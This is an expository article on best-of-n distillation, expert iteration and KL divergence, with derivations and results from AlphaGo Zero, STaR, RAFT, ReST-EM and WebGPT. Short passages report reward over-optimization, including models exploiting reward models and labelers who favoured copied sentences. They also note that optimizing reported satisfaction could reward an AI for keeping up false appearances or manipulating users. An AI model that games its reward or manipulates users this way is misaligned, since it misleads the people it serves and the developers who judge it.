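# Best-of-n distillation and the KL cost of training human selection into a generator

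## Choosing among a model's outputs and training it on the choices

A simple way to get better output from a generative model, a program that produces text, images or other material, is to ask for n outputs and keep the best. In best-of-n distillation, developers train the model so that its first attempt resembles what this selection would have kept. The method belongs to a wider family, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit language models to people's preferences.

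Suppose a woman asks a language model for four drafts of a letter to her landlord, sends one and deletes the other three. The company that runs the model records her request with the draft she kept, does the same for many other customers, and trains the model further on those pairs. The next time, she asks for a single draft, and it resembles the one she would have picked out of four. She has less to read, and she never sees the drafts she would have deleted.

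Choices make good training material partly because they are easy to make. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A choice can also express a preference about tone or politeness, where no single answer is correct.

### Base model, chooser and best-of-n

For a given prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output y. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Four drafts of the same letter differ because they are independent draws from this distribution.

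The base model, also called the reference model, is the generator before any selection or preference training. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers most often use a model they have already trained to follow instructions, rather than one that has only learned to continue web text.

The chooser is whoever or whatever picks among the drafts. People cannot read sixteen drafts of every answer that a popular service gives, so developers usually train a stand-in for them, a reward model. This is a network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a score, r(x, y). Its training data are human comparisons, and the usual recipe, which Liu and colleagues trace to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952, assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

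probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises an output's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points raises it to 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

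The people who supply comparisons have different preferences, but the recipe also assumes they share the same ones, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring the differences can bias the scores. The reward model's score is therefore a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality people want. Optimizing the proxy too far can lower the true reward, a problem called over-optimization. Its symptoms in language models, according to Lambert, include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong.

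Best-of-n combines the two parts by drawing n independent outputs from the base model for one prompt and keeping the one that the chooser ranks highest. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the base model. The procedure doesn't change the model itself. Lambert mentions that related techniques often run behind the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use extra computation on each query. Because the base model writes every output, selection can make an output more or less common but cannot add any that the base model would never write.

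### Paying for the choice once

To keep the benefit without repeated sampling, a developer can train the model on the selected outputs. Lambert describes the steps: collect prompts, generate several completions for each, score them with the reward model, and train the starting model on the highest-scoring completions, using the same loss function as in instruction training.

The rule for selecting completions in the third step affects what the model learns. Lambert's example is a table of five prompts with four scored completions each. Taking the best completion for each prompt gives one completion per prompt. Taking the five highest scores in the whole table gives two completions for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose completions all scored low. The second rule therefore selects among prompts as well as completions. Strictly speaking, best-of-n is the first rule, which selects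 only among completions for the same prompt.

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe such training as amortization: the search for a good answer is done during training and its results are stored in the generator's weights, instead of being repeated for each request. For example, a hypothetical service that gives a million answers a day and picks each from sixteen drafts has to generate sixteen million drafts a day. To train on the picks instead, it might draw sixteen drafts for each of 50,000 prompts, or 800,000 drafts. It would also need computation for the training run, but after that it would generate only one draft per answer. The service would lose some flexibility, because switching to a new reward model would require another round of training, whereas a service that still samples and selects can switch overnight.

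*Definitions*, the glossary of Lambert's book, uses "distillation" for the broader practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In best-of-n distillation, the stronger "model" can be the same generator with a chooser attached, and the aim is for one sample from the trained model to follow the same distribution as the best-of-n pick. Several algorithms are designed to do this, including those in *BOND* (2024) and *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. The oldest method is simply to train the generator on the winning outputs.

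### Measuring how far the model has moved

Both selection and training change how often each output appears. For a single output, the natural measure of the change is the likelihood ratio: how many times likelier the new model makes that output than the base model does. For the whole distribution, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average, over outputs of the new model, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Writing p for the new model and q for the base model,

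KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y|x) · ln [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two models have identical distributions and positive otherwise.

Suppose a base model has only two possible outputs, A and B, and produces each half the time. After training on people's choices it produces A 90% of the time and B 10%. The likelihood ratios are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B, so

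KL = 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

Swapping the two models changes the result to 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats. People in the field often say "KL distance", but a true distance would be the same in both directions. Lambert treats the phrase as a colloquialism.

The direction of the divergence matters because it determines which model's outputs set the weights in the average, and in the formula above the new model's do. If training removes an output that the base model produced 10% of the time, and the probabilities of the remaining outputs rise in proportion, the divergence is only 0.11 nats, because the removed output gets no weight. If training instead raises an output's probability from one in a million to one in ten, the divergence is about 1.06 nats, ten times as much. Measured in the opposite direction, the divergence for the removal would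 be infinite. The usual KL divergence therefore increases little when a model stops producing an output and much more when it starts producing one that was rare. This is a drawback in a measure of selection, since much of selection consists of discarding outputs.

The divergence discussed so far is for a single prompt. A model's divergence can be large on some prompts and zero on others, so papers report an average over a set of prompts, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines it. A model that diverges by 0.74 nats on half the prompts and not at all on the rest has the same average as one that diverges by 0.37 nats on every prompt. The average also depends on which prompts the developer chose to include.

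Developers estimate the divergence because they can't sum the formula over every possible text. In Lambert's outline, they sample an output from the new model, compute the log-probability of each of its tokens under both models, add these up for each model, and subtract the base model's total from the new model's. The mean of many such differences approximates the divergence. A single difference can be a poor estimate. In the example above, a sample of A gives +0.59 and a sample of B gives −1.61, although the divergence can never be negative. The method also needs token probabilities from both models, so someone who can only read the finished model's outputs can't use it.

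### Training with a penalty on divergence

KL divergence also has a place inside training. Instead of sampling and picking, a developer can adjust the model directly to raise its average score, and subtract a charge for moving away from the base model. The objective is to choose p so as to maximize

(average of r(x, y) over outputs of p) − β · KL(p ‖ q)

averaged over prompts. This is KL-regularized training, and the positive number β sets the strength of the charge. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one, as Lambert puts it, leaves the optimizer freer to chase reward. He also describes much of the research on RLHF as the study of how to spend a "KL budget".

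Penalizing KL divergence from the initial model has two justifications. First, the reward model may score unfamiliar outputs wrongly, because it was trained on comparisons between outputs like those of the earlier model. Second, the penalty is meant to preserve skills. Beirami and colleagues take a small divergence to imply that the base model's abilities have largely survived. Lambert reports some experimental support from a study by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which the loss of old skills tracked the divergence very closely (R² = 0.96), although they measured the divergence in the other direction, weighting by the initial model's probabilities.

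The objective has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

p*(y|x) = q(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each output's new probability is its base probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divided by Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the two-output example, if A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, the solution with β = 5 is 55/45, close to the base model's 50/50. With β = 0.2, A gets more than 99% of the probability. The 90/10 split occurs at β ≈ 0.455, where exp(1/β) equals 9.

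Liu and colleagues rearrange the formula to show that the reward equals β times the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. With β = 0.455 and the ratios 1.8 and 0.2, this recovers the reward gap between A and B, 0.455 · (ln 1.8 − ln 0.2) ≈ 1. If a model reached the exact optimum, anyone who knew β and could query both models could recover all of the chooser's scores, up to that constant, but real training only approximates the optimum.

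### Win rate

Divergence measures how much a model has changed, but not whether people like the change. The usual measure of preference is the win rate, which is how often people, or the reward model standing in for them, prefer the new model's output to the base model's output on the same prompt. In the example, if everyone prefers A to B and identical outputs count as half a win, the 90/10 model has a win rate of 70% against the 50/50 model. It produces A against the base model's B in 45% of comparisons, and the two tie in 50%.

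In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) justify using win rate as the measure. They ask what conditions a score for a generative model must meet if it is based only on comparison data. When there is one prompt and one output on each side, the score should rise with the probability that people prefer the model's output. When there is a mixture of prompts or outputs, each should count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that only win rates meet both conditions, where "win rates" includes versions that rescale the preference probabilities before averaging them. A win rate depends on the opponent, though, so a 70% win rate against the base model does not determine the win rate against another model.

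The standard way to compare methods in this field is to plot win rate or reward against KL divergence. Best-of-n traces a curve on such a plot, because increasing n, the number of drafts, raises both the reward and the divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) treats this divergence as a "distortion cost". A short formula, whose value is a little below the logarithm of n, relates the divergence to n.

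### What the rejected drafts leave behind

When the woman picked her own letter, it was clear how much selection had taken place, because she kept one of four drafts. After the model is trained on picks like hers, it writes a single draft, and a reader cannot tell from that draft whether each pick was made from two candidates or two hundred, or how carefully people chose.

KL divergence is an obvious candidate for recovering that information. Selection produces divergence from the base model only if it favors some outputs over others, and a consistent chooser produces more divergence with more drafts to choose from. If the company had kept one draft in four at random, the kept drafts would follow the base model's own distribution, and training on them would ideally leave the model unchanged. For the same reason, Lambert suggests pairing every reward-selected training run with a control trained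 on random picks.

In the small example, a chooser who always prefers A ends up with B only when every draft is B, so three drafts give a split of 87.5/12.5 and four give about 94/6. The 90/10 model lies between them. But a chooser who sees four drafts and picks at random one time in ten gives about 89/11, and KL-regularized training reaches exactly 90/10 without anyone picking from a set of drafts. These models are all at a similar distance from the base model, so it is unclear how much we can infer from a trained generator's divergence from its base model about the amount of choosing that went into it.

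## Expert iteration, from board games to language models, 2017 to 2023

The practice of training a model on the best of its own attempts came to language models from board games, where researchers named it expert iteration. One round has four steps:

1. A fast network assigns probabilities to the possible moves or answers.
2. A slower procedure, the "expert", consults the network many times and finds something better than the network's first guess. In a game, the procedure is a search through future moves. For a language model, it can be as simple as drawing many answers and discarding the bad ones.
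3. Training adjusts the network so that it produces the expert's result directly.
4. The next round starts from the adjusted network, whose better proposals also make the slow procedure stronger.

When the loop repeats, divergence can be measured from either the previous round's model or the base model. A tenth-round model may be close to the ninth-round model that produced its training data but very far from the base model.

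### Hex and Go

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a network to play Hex on a 9×9 board without any human games. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect one pair of opposite sides. The training used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations from the current position and spends more of them on moves that have gone well so far. The network learned to predict the moves preferred by a search of 10,000 simulations, and then guided the next searches. The search therefore discovered good moves for the network to learn, whereas in standard reinforcement learning the network has to discover them itself. The resulting network was stronger than one trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method. The final program, which still searched before each move, won 75.3%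 of its games against MoHex, a former computer Hex champion.

Later that year DeepMind published a much larger version of the loop for Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with random play. Its network outputs a probability p(a) for every move a and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, and counts how often the search visited each move. The visit counts give the search probabilities π(a), which the network learns to imitate. The result of the game, z, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v learns to predict it. Training minimizes

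(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The middle term trains the network to imitate the search, and it is smallest when their probabilities are equal. The last term discourages large network weights, θ.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human experts' moves. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

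A larger network, trained for 40 days, absorbed a great deal of the search into its weights, but far from all of it. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The same network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. It was still nearly as strong as the 2015 program that beat the European champion, which scored 3,144 using search on 176 graphics processors. Some gap is built into the training loop, because every improvement in the network also improves the search it is trained to match.

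### A person in the slow step

AlphaGo Zero needs a game with a winner, but Christiano's post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) proposes the same structure for tasks without one. He says the search "amplifies" the network, and training then distills the amplified behavior back into it. The loop settles when amplification no longer changes the network's decisions. He argued that if someone could find an amplification step that made a system more capable without changing what it was trying to do, repeating that step might produce powerful systems that remained safe.

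*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) made a person part of the slow step. The person receives a question, asks a copy of the model a fixed number of subquestions, and combines the replies into a final answer. The model then learns to give that answer directly. At first its replies are useless, so it learns only what the person can answer alone. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. To save the person's time, a second network learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and generates the training data.

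Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of examples for ordinary training. A hard-coded algorithm split the questions instead of a person. The experiments therefore show that the loop can be stable without an external score, but not whether people can split real problems well enough.

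In expert iteration for games, the rules supply the objective that the search optimizes, whereas in iterated amplification the only objective is whatever the person has in mind when combining the answers. Readers discussing Christiano's post pointed out that every game of Go has a winner, even one between two bad players, which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. In reply, one commenter agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" in this sense than iterated amplification in general.

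### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

*STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), replaced the game result with an answer key. The method needs a large set of questions with known answers and about ten examples of written reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question. The developers keep the attempts whose final answer is correct, train on them, and use the improved model to generate the next round of attempts. Each round of training restarts from the original model to avoid overfitting.

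Problems that the model always gets wrong contribute nothing to this loop. For those problems, Zelikman and colleagues used a method they call rationalization. They put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, asked the model for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed.

The base model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, it scored 36.6% when shown a few worked examples and 60.0% after training on the answers alone. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model thirty times larger. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, STaR raised the score from 3.1% to 10.7%, while training on answers alone reached 5.8%. In arithmetic, one round of training with hints raised accuracy on two-digit addition from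 under 1% to 32%.

### Why imitating the selected outputs is maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood means adjusting a model to make a given set of data as probable as possible. In STaR and its successors, the data are the model's own outputs after filtering. Let q be the model that generates the outputs, and let a(x, y) be 1 if output y passes the filter for prompt x and 0 if it fails. The outputs that pass follow the distribution

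s(y|x) = q(y|x) · a(x, y) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the probability that a single output passes. Training a new model p on them minimizes the average of −ln p(y|x) over draws from s, and this average splits into two parts:

average of −ln p(y|x) = H(s) + KL(s ‖ p)

H(s), the entropy of the selected outputs, does not depend on p. The loss is therefore smallest when p equals s, and a perfectly trained model would write what the old model wrote on the occasions when it passed. Each passing output becomes 1/Z(x) times as likely as before, so the divergence of this ideal model from the old one is

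KL(s ‖ q) = ln(1/Z(x))

For this kind of selection, the divergence depends on how often the old model succeeds, not on how many attempts the developer samples. If the old model solves a problem one time in four, the divergence on that problem is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If it solves the problem one time in a hundred, the divergence is 4.61 nats, and if it always succeeds, the divergence is zero. A developer who draws 4,000 attempts and keeps every correct one has more data than a developer who draws 40, but both are training toward the same distribution.

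A second round with the same filter would leave this ideal model unchanged, since all its outputs would already pass. Later rounds help in practice because training on finite samples is imperfect and skill carries over from one problem to another. In STaR's arithmetic experiment, accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) derive a more general version from expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. Here, the first step reweights the current model's outputs by a function of their reward, and the second fits the model to the reweighted outputs by maximum likelihood. When rewards are either 0 or 1, this gives the filter above. If the weight is exp(r), the first step gives the tilted distribution with β = 1, which is also the optimum of KL-regularized training.

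Singh and colleagues' algorithm, ReST-EM, samples many solutions per problem, keeps the correct ones, trains on them and repeats the process a few times. They ran it on Google's PaLM 2 models with 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. Training on the models' own correct solutions gave larger gains than training on solutions written by people. The improvement shrank after a couple of rounds. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to the small set of problems.

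ReST-EM simplifies Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced earlier in 2023 for graded rewards. ReST generates a set of outputs and trains on it several times, each time with a higher minimum reward. When rewards are only 0 or 1, every threshold between them selects the same outputs, so ReST-EM needs only one training pass per set. It also restarts from the base model in each round, while ReST continues from the latest model. Singh and colleagues found that restarting gave about the same performance on the training task and much better performance on other tasks, so two models can learn equally well from selection and still differ in what else training changed.

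### Ranking outputs with a reward model

Most requests have no answer key, so Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, used a reward model to choose outputs instead. This makes their method a direct ancestor of best-of-n distillation. In each round they took 2,048 prompts, drew K outputs for each, kept the one with the highest score and trained the current model on the outputs they kept. Meta used a similar selection step to train its Llama 2 chat models the same year.

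LLaMA-7B, already trained on the preferred replies in a dataset of conversations, started with an average reward of 0.772. RAFT with K = 32 raised it to 2.294. PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, reached 2.077 with a stronger KL penalty and 2.16 with a weaker one. PPO also has to hold four models in memory at once, while RAFT needs only one at a time because sampling, scoring and training are separate steps.

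Larger values of K helped, with diminishing returns. In runs at a lower sampling temperature, which makes outputs less varied, the final reward was 2.180 for K = 8, 2.251 for K = 16 and 2.329 for K = 32. Dong and colleagues give a bound that helps explain this. If rewards lie within a range of width B, picking the best of K samples can raise the average by at most B·√(ln K / 2), so going from 8 samples to 32 raises the bound by only 29%.

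As with AlphaGo Zero, the trained model kept only part of the gain from selection. Picking the best of 32 outputs from the starting model gave an average reward of 3.43. After about ten rounds of training on outputs picked this way, a single output from the RAFT model scored 2.294, a little over half of the gain. This comparison is rough because the sampling and test settings may have differed. In theory, two perfect rounds of best-of-n with the same chooser equal one round of best-of-n², so ten rounds should have taken the model far beyond best-of-32. The number of outputs and rounds in a training log is therefore a poor guide to how much selection the finished model contains.

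Dong and colleagues also tried subtracting a KL penalty from the reward before ranking the outputs. With K = 8, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered the final reward from 2.143 to 2.029. Every run picked one output in eight, so the penalty changed how far the model moved by changing which output ranked first.

### When the chooser picks the wrong output

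The methods so far use a rule, a reward model or a person to select good outputs. Only a rule that defines success exactly leaves no gap between what it selects and what the developers want. The rules of Go, for example, define which player has won. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so the only remaining risk is that the formal statement does not mean what its author intended.

Answer keys come close to this, but they can only be used to check the conclusion, not the reasoning. Guessing gets about 20% of CommonsenseQA questions right. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied attempts produced more answers that were correct but had faulty reasoning, and that training on these made the model worse. Singh and colleagues had the same problem with hints in preliminary experiments, so they left hints out of ReST-EM.

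A reward model can be wrong about the output as a whole. RAFT's reward model agreed with human choices on 75.48% of held-out comparisons. When it ranks 32 outputs, the winner is likely to be good, but it is also more likely than average to be overrated. At this scale, the errors did not cancel the benefit of selection. In a blind test on 100 prompts, seven human judges preferred the K = 32 model to the K = 8 model 40 times and preferred the K = 8 model 24 times, with 36 ties. They also preferred the K = 32 model to the more strongly penalized PPO model by 66 to 14. These samples are small and don't show what happens when selection goes much further.

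Reward models are trained to predict people's preferences, but people's choices can differ from what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example that training a system to maximize users' reported satisfaction could reward it for keeping up false appearances or manipulating them. Some work is also too large or complex for anyone to judge by reading it. These effects build up when people choose repeatedly and developers retrain on every choice. Researchers developed the theory of this process mainly from 2024 on.

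### Expert iteration since 2025

Theorem proving still uses the loop in nearly its original form. Theorem-proving programs often write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to *TaoBench* (2026), the DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 families all improve by learning from their successful proofs and from theorems split into smaller goals. They depend heavily on the definitions in one mathematical library, so it is unclear how well they work with others.

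*Compile to Compress* (2026) applies expert iteration to repairing proofs. The prover revises its last failed attempt until the proof is correct or the budget runs out, and the successful repairs become training data. The prover's mistakes change as it gets better at repairs, so the data must come from its current attempts. Such specialized training matters less than it did. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models, which often needed extra training to write Lean a few years ago, have largely caught up with specialized ones.

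For reasoning in ordinary language, the standard method is now policy-gradient training, usually GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and raises the probability of those above the group's average while lowering the probability of the others. It therefore also learns from failures, and it draws new samples at every step. STaR is still used as a baseline, for example in *EpiCaR* (2026), which notes that STaR's accuracy gains often come with much worse calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

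Comparisons differ on how much GRPO improves on training only on correct answers. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, was competitive with both GRPO and PPO. They attributed GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts for which every answer is wrong. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a clear gap between GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) on counting puzzles with whole-number answers. For RFT, he drew 192 answers per prompt from the base model in a single round and trained on all the correct ones. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 67.3% of the test problems.

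| Training prompts | After RFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Mixed, limited to those the base model sometimes solves | 66.9% | 77.8% |

One likely reason is that keeping every correct answer fills the training set with easy problems. On the mixed prompts, only 595 of the 7,961 answers RFT kept were to hard prompts, while most of GRPO's gain came on hard test problems. Another is that RFT learned from the base model's old samples. When Chaudhry ran three rounds on the limited set, with new samples each time, RFT closed 3.2 points of its 10.9-point gap with GRPO, although rerunning a test on another machine could shift a score by up to 2.3 points. Xiong and colleagues resampled at every iteration and had about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry had at most 100, so the two results are compatible. RFT seems to do worst when it has few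 prompts and a single batch of samples.

Some developers combine selection with reinforcement learning. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses rejection sampling, then GRPO on the cases the model has not yet mastered. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to select partly written solutions, then has the model complete them afresh and trains it by reinforcement learning. This beat plain GRPO on programming tests.

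In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO made correct answers much more common without extending the range of problems that the model could solve. A single randomly sampled answer was correct 42.5% of the time for the base model and 70% to 77% of the time after GRPO. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98% of a set of 100 problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

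## The log n formula and KL as a unit of optimization, 2019 to 2022

While some researchers trained models on selected outputs, a group at OpenAI trained them directly against a reward model. The group first used KL divergence to limit this training, and later to measure how far it had moved the model. By 2022 some of its members were measuring optimization in nats for both selection and training.

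### A penalty for leaving the base model

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, on people's choices. In two of the tasks, people read a passage from a book and picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four possible continuations, depending on the task. Offering four continuations instead of two gave more information per reading of the passage. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the picks, then used PPO to train the language model on the reward model's score minus a KL penalty of strength β. The penalty was an idea from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues.

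Ziegler and colleagues wanted the KL penalty to preserve variety, since the penalty is large when a model concentrates on a few outputs, and to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were valid. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the base model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness.

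Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target divergence and let β vary, so that they could compare runs that had moved equally far from the base model. A controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, changing it by at most 2% per step. The targets were 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 nats for happiness.

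In another experiment, the reward was a known function, a classifier of positive and negative product reviews, so Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence from the base model. They drew many continuations from the base model and weighted each by exp(r/β), which approximates the tilted distribution. After two million training samples, PPO's reward was still well below this optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. Two models can therefore have the same KL divergence from the base model but different gains in reward.

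The penalty did not protect against poor choices by the labelers. In a summarization task, the model trained on 60,000 human labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were looking for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. The labels were also noisy. The researchers and the labelers agreed on the best of four Reddit summaries 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

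Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summarization with larger models and closer supervision of the labelers. They started from a model already trained on human-written summaries and kept the KL penalty, measuring divergence from that model. The penalty was again meant to preserve variety and to keep outputs similar to those the reward model had seen. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger without preference training did so 43% of the time.

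They also tested what happens when the penalty is too weak. They trained a series of models with different values of β against an earlier reward model, and asked labelers to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred them less often, though the reward model still predicted a high preference. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. One model in the series had a KL divergence of 250 nats.

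### Deriving the formula

Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to optimize against the same reward models. A footnote in their appendix gives its divergence from the base model, without a derivation:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation is short if no two outputs have the same score. Let u be an output's quantile, the probability that a fresh output from the base model scores lower. An output with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the base model's outputs. The quantiles of the base model's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however their scores are distributed.

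An output at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 outputs all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws can be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies the density at u by

n · uⁿ⁻¹

With n = 4, the likelihood ratio is 4 for the best output and 0.5 for the median one. It equals 1 at about the 63rd percentile (u ≈ 0.63), so picking the best of four makes the top 37% of outputs more common and the rest rarer.

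The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the winners, whose quantiles have density n · uⁿ⁻¹:

KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du

The last integral is the average of ln u over the winners. Integration by parts gives −1/n for it, and the formula follows.

| n | ln n | Divergence of best-of-n, in nats | Chance that the winner is in the base model's top 1/n |
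|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 75.0% |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 68.4% |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 64.4% |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 63.5% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 63.2% |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.0 | 63.2% |

The last column shows why the divergence is less than ln n. If selection always returned an output from the top 1/n, with each of those outputs n times as likely as before, the divergence would be exactly ln n. On average, n draws include one output from the top 1/n, but sometimes they include none, and the winner then comes from further down, where the likelihood ratio is smaller. As n grows, the shortfall approaches one nat. Picking the best of 1,000 drafts gives the same divergence as always drawing from the top 1/368 of the base model's outputs.

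The formula depends only on n, not on the prompt, the base model or the reward model. Anyone who knows n can therefore calculate the divergence without sampling, which is a large part of the formula's appeal. A useless reward model that gave every possible text an arbitrary but fixed score would produce the same 3.17 nats at n = 64 as a perfect one.

The KL divergences from repeated rounds also do not sum to the total divergence from the base model. Two perfect rounds of best-of-4 with the same chooser are equivalent to one round of best-of-16. Each round moves the model 0.64 nats from the previous model, for a sum of 1.27 nats, but the final model is 1.84 nats from the base model.

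The derivation assumes that outputs are continuous, so each individual text has probability zero. Language models have discrete outputs, and researchers later proved that for them the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence.

### WebGPT and the reuse of samples

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning on a harder task. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser and citing its sources. Most of the questions came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. They first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and used it either to train the model further using PPO with a KL penalty, or to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers from the imitation model.

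With the largest model, people preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning. They also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues suggest four reasons for the difference:

- Sixty-four attempts use much more computation per question than one.
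- The web is unpredictable, and 64 attempts can visit many more sites before the reward model judges, with hindsight, what they found.
- The reward model had learned mainly from answers by the imitation model and best-of-n, so reinforcement learning may have found its errors more easily.
- Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, and best-of-n needs none.

The second reason limits what distillation can achieve. A model that answers once can learn to search better, but it can't predict which of 64 searches will turn up a good page. Some of the benefit of choosing among attempts depended on information that wasn't available in any single attempt.

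Applying best-of-n to the reinforcement-learning model gave little improvement over best-of-n alone. Both methods exploit the same reward model, and reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from.

Testing many values of n is expensive if each one needs fresh samples. An appendix to *WebGPT* describes a way around this. The developer draws N answers to a question once and sorts them from worst to best by the score of the reward model that does the choosing. Every group of n answers from this batch is a fair example of n independent draws. The answer in position i is the best of its group whenever the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 answers below it, so its share of the wins is

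wᵢ = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five answers and n = 2, there are ten pairs. The best answer wins four of them, the next wins three, then two, one and zero. To predict the quality of best-of-2, the developer averages the five answers' true rewards with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Other values of n need only different weights.

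For large N, each weight is close to n · uⁿ⁻¹ / N, where u = i/N, so the estimator is a finite version of the derivation above. It also resembles Ziegler and colleagues' use of exp(r/β), since both methods reweight one batch of base-model samples to estimate what a different distribution would produce.

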